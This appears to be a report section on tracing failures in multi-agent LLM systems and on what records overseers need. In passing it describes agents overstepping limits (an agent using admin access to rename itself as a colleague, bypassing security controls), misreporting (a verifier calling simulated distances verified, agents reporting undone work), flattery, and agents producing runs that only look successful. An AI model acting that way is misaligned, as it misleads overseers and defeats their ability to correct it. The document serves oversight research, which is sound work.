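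This saving can reduce accuracy, because only the subagent reads the evidence. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams on the web-search tasks. For all three companies' models, teams with strong subagents did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents. Wang and Mannby (2026) found in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* that an orchestrator noticed a warning sign in all 180 runs in which it read the source itself, while a weaker subagent mentioned the sign in its summary in only 96 of 180.

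An overseer who reads only the final answer can't tell whether a warning was absent from the source or lost in a summary. The overseer can reduce this risk without reading every transcript. Comparing each brief with the original question takes little time and would have exposed the mix-up between the novel and the song. For the few findings that the answer depends on, the overseer should open the source, or at least have the strongest available model read it directly.

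## Finding where a failed run went wrong

When a delegated task fails, somebody has to find out which agent or instruction to fix. Failure attribution means identifying the agent responsible and the step where the run went wrong. The step is usually much harder to find than the agent.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

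Wang and colleagues trace the failure to a much earlier step, the decision to rename an account instead of looking Alex up in the directory. Someone who opens the log at the end sees an agent waiting, and might decide that it needs a time limit. A time limit would have ended the wait, but the agent still wouldn't have copied the repository.

Researchers define the step at which a run was lost differently. In Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, it is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define it as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to verify facts, lets it through, they choose the second agent's step, because the run could still have been saved until then. Under the Who&When definition, it would be the first agent's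 step. Taken literally, Chen and colleagues' definition puts the decisive step of the Alex Turner run near its end, since the agent could have looked Alex up on almost any of those 81 turns.

### What a log of outputs leaves out

TraceElephant (Chen et al., April 2026) is a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. Captain-Agent has a manager that assembles a new team for each task, Magentic-One has an orchestrator and a fixed team, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software. A proxy between each system and its language model recorded every request and reply, so the record didn't depend on the agents' own reports. For each step, the record contains everything the agent received, what the agent wrote, and any tool calls. For each run, it also contains the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design.

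Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step from the full record. Even so, they often disagreed about the step. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Chen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, inspect the runs and name the agent and the step.

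| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

With the full record the model found the right step in about 67 of the 220 runs, and with outputs alone in about 37. (The paper calls this a 76% drop. The drop is 43%; going from outputs to the full record is a gain of 76%.)

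A log of outputs shows the order of events but not what information each agent received. In the hypothetical hand-off from the previous section, the log would show that the reviewer's question came before the subagent's report, but not whether the subagent received the question. A developer therefore couldn't tell whether the subagent ignored the question or the orchestrator left it out of the brief. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 runs in Who&When, whose logs contain only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of them.

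The comparison probably overstates the loss a little. The labels came from people who had read the full records, so a model with only the outputs could be marked wrong for an answer that was reasonable given what it saw. The model also had the correct answer to each task, or the test results. Without these, which is closer to an overseer's position, its accuracy on steps fell from 30% to 26% even with the full record.

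Early errors were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, the model named the decisive step 8% of the time when it was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Searching by halves, the kind of search recursive debate depends on, also did badly. GPT-4o found the right step 13% of the time when it had to say which half of the run contained the error, then which half of that half, and so on, compared with 28% when it read the whole run at once.

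Running the system again from a suspected step, with the mistake corrected, raised accuracy on steps from 30% to 33%.

### Scores from later in 2026

Newer methods have improved on this only modestly. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to find the step where a run went wrong from a larger model's internal activations as it reads the run. The small model was right on 35.7% of TraceElephant's Captain-Agent runs and 27.0% of its Magentic-One runs. Chen and colleagues' best method had reached about 33% on each when given the correct answers, and 26% and 28% without them. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five newer models on TraceElephant, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and they scored between 9.6% and 24.3%. But it cut every request to 3,000 characters, which removed much of the input that the benchmark is meant to provide.

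Scores on Who&When have risen further. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent GPT and Claude models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the benchmark's short runs and 25% to 39% of its long ones.

Jin and colleagues report the highest figure, 91.4%, on a newer collection, Who&When Pro. Their model had trained on other runs from the same collection, and random guessing gets 26%, so the runs must be short. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) also warns that a method can score well by learning where in a run the labelled step tends to fall. Results on long runs are still poor. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), where the median run has 145 steps, the best method found the right step 24.1% of the time. The same method got 41.8% on Who&When, where the median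 is 10 steps, but the tasks also differ.

An overseer would do better to ask an AI helper for a shortlist of possible faulty steps than for a single one. In Jin and colleagues' study, the five top-ranked steps included the one labelled as faulty in 78% of Captain-Agent runs, though those runs average only about 20 model calls, so five guesses cover a large share of the steps in many of them. Helpers are also better at identifying the kind of fault than its location. In *VERSE* (2026), which planted known faults in successful runs, the first guess was right about the kind of fault 62.0% of the time and about the exact step 36.9% of the time.

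### Evidence that the agents already had

In their main study, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six systems, 88 of them from Who&When. For each run, they recorded where the error entered, how it spread, and whether anything in the log contradicted it.

In the Who&When runs, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of the 68. In 60 (88%), an agent either had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

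An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the orchestrator changed its next action but kept the false belief that had led to the previous one, so the same loop came back in another form.

These figures cover only failed runs. If an agent notices the contrary evidence in time and corrects the mistake, the run may succeed and be left out of the sample. The 88% therefore does not measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, and unsurprisingly, no correction in the sample fully worked. The 72% is more useful to an overseer because it suggests that after a failure, the evidence is usually somewhere in the log.

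Claude did all the annotation, with a separate copy reading each run, and the study has no figure for how well people would agree with its records. Wang and colleagues could compare only the origins with human labels. Claude chose the step that people had labelled as decisive in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, and chose that step or one next to it in 52 (59%). It chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11. Some difference is expected, because Claude was looking for the point where the error entered, which can come before the decisive mistake. But coming within one step is easy in a short run, where three adjacent steps may be a third of the total. Claude came that close in only 45% of the long runs.

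If Claude tends to pick steps that are too early, the true median is later than 18%. TraceElephant's human labels partly support the finding. They cluster early in Magentic-One and SWE-Agent runs but are spread throughout Captain-Agent runs. Nobody has checked the 72% against human labels.

A simple text search, which didn't depend on Claude, showed that a content filter at the model's provider stopped the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 long Who&When runs. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. Some of those agents may well have made real mistakes earlier, but someone who read only the labels wouldn't learn that the final answer came from the software.

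### Which failures people notice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied failures from the user's side in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They identified 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. In July and August 2026, they asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Each person rated five kinds, so each kind had 14 to 17 raters.

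People had most often experienced failures they could see in the agent's replies. Of those asked, 15 of 17 had met an agent that gave in to them against the evidence, 13 of 16 had met excessive flattery or apology, and 13 of 17 had met overconfidence. The failures that people rated as both serious and hard to notice happen out of sight. They include bypassing a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, giving subagents too much power, and reporting work the agent never did. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the more serious ones tended to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing.

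These ratings are people's expectations about written scenarios, and nobody tested whether they would notice the failures in practice. Only 5 of 17 said that one of their agents had bypassed a security control, but the true number could be higher because people can't report failures they missed.

Memory is also a poor guide to failures. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure. Their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds, and nobody mentioned flattery. An overseer who waits for complaints will get a distorted picture of what goes wrong. One participant had learned to read the list of changed lines every time rather than trust the agent's summary.

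Mittal and colleagues propose changes to the interface at three points:

- Before the run, show how the agent has understood the task, perhaps with a rehearsal that changes nothing, so that the user can correct it.
- During the run, group the agent's actions by goal and subgoal instead of listing them by time, and point out changes of plan.
- Afterwards, show evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or a short replay, so that the user needn't rely on the agent's report.

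They haven't tested these ideas, and an interface can make people feel better informed than they are. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface for finding errors improved people's confidence more than their accuracy. Grouping actions by subgoal is also risky because, if the agent chooses the subgoals, the display will have the same gaps as the agent's plan, just as ten headings about gardening would have hidden the malicious link. The user's original request should stay on the screen beside the subgoals.

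### What a record has to contain

Zhu and Pu tested which parts of a record a reader needs to find where a failure began. In their artificial runs, one component picks the wrong item, such as the wrong customer order, and the later steps process it without raising an error until a final check fails. With the full record, five models found the origin in 34% to 97% of runs. They then removed the content of the agents' decisions and kept the kind of data that standard monitoring tools collect, such as events, tools and statuses. The models still recognised almost every failed run, but found the origin in at most 0.5% of runs.

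Together with the other studies, this suggests four things to store:

- The brief, in the exact words the agent received, next to the user's request. In about a fifth of Wang and colleagues' Captain-Agent runs the error entered before the work began, mostly because the manager had given its team a garbled or different task.
- The inputs to each step, and the choice the agent made. When Zhu and Pu hid the choice, accuracy fell to zero for all five models. *CoLFA* (2026) points out that the inputs needed to judge one step may be in other agents' records.
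- The source of each fact: a page, a file, a tool result, or a note that there is none. Hiding sources cost Zhu and Pu's models between 19 and 80 percentage points. Wang and colleagues judged that tracking sources would have been the most direct defence in 20 of their 95 runs, more than any other measure, though they didn't rerun anything to check.
- Links that show which later step used which earlier result. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had GPT-4o reconstruct these links from the logs of Who&When. Accuracy on steps was 33% on long runs and 50% on short ones, compared with 19% and 29% when GPT-4o picked out suspicious steps directly.

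The evidence for links is the weakest of the four. Hiding them did little harm in Zhu and Pu's runs and sometimes helped. The record must also identify who acted at each step, which made a large difference in the same tests.

*One Step at a Time* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that performed 14 percentage points worse than expected. Its step records showed that it checked whether to escalate a case before checking whether the case was already resolved. Swapping the two checks cut the shortfall to 4 points. With only the final answers, somebody would have had to read hundreds of conversations to find the problem.

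When a run's record doesn't show where an error started, a model asked to diagnose the run may still name an origin. Zhu and Pu built pairs of runs whose visible records were identical although the errors had started in different places, and told the models to say when the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these records, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 87.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max every time. Asking the models to rule out the alternatives first reduced the rate to zero for Opus 5 and 39% for GPT-5.5, but made no difference for the other two.

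### Fitting the record to the reader's time

A complete record can be too long to read. Wang and colleagues left out seven logs of over 200,000 characters because, in their view, no person or model reads that much in one pass. Suppose a run has 30 steps, each step produces 500 words, and each agent receives everything written before it. The outputs come to 15,000 words, about an hour's reading. The inputs add 217,500 words, which brings the reading time to more than 15 hours, though nearly all of that text is repetition. The software should therefore store each message once and note which steps received it.

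Showing readers less of a run can also help them locate the error more accurately, provided the relevant parts remain. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that removing irrelevant detail, while keeping the context in which each agent was called, raised accuracy at identifying the step where the run went wrong by 8.1 points, to 50.0%. But the software has to store the details it hides, since one that looks irrelevant during the run may turn out to be the cause.

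With links in place, a person can start from the wrong answer and work backwards. Wang and colleagues recorded a median of five hops between the origin and the visible failure, so the person might need to open only about six entries. They would still have to choose which fact to follow at each hop, and a wrong choice leads away from the error. They should check any fact that has no source first, since this takes as little effort as comparing the briefs with the user's request.

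Following error messages is less reliable. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents a viewer in which users click on marked errors and can restart the run from an earlier point with new instructions. In one of its examples, the marked errors included an overlong command and an invalid tool call. A false belief may not trigger an error mark, and the Alex Turner run may have had none where it mattered.

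Privacy is a reason to keep less of the record, because full records can contain personal data and trade secrets. Chen and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive fields, but when Zhu and Pu redacted all the content of TraceElephant's runs, none of their five models found the right step in any run. Restricting who may open the record would do less damage. Deleting the record early does as much damage as redacting it. It might take months for anyone to notice that expired tokens still work, and by then Claude Code's default settings would have deleted the subagent's transcript.

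All these methods also need somebody to know that the run failed. *Annotrace* (2026) points out that a scheme that labels only whole runs counts any run with a correct answer as a success, whatever happened along the way. A dishonest agent would try to produce runs that look successful, and nobody would think to trace them. An overseer should therefore spend some reading time on a random sample of runs that appear successful.
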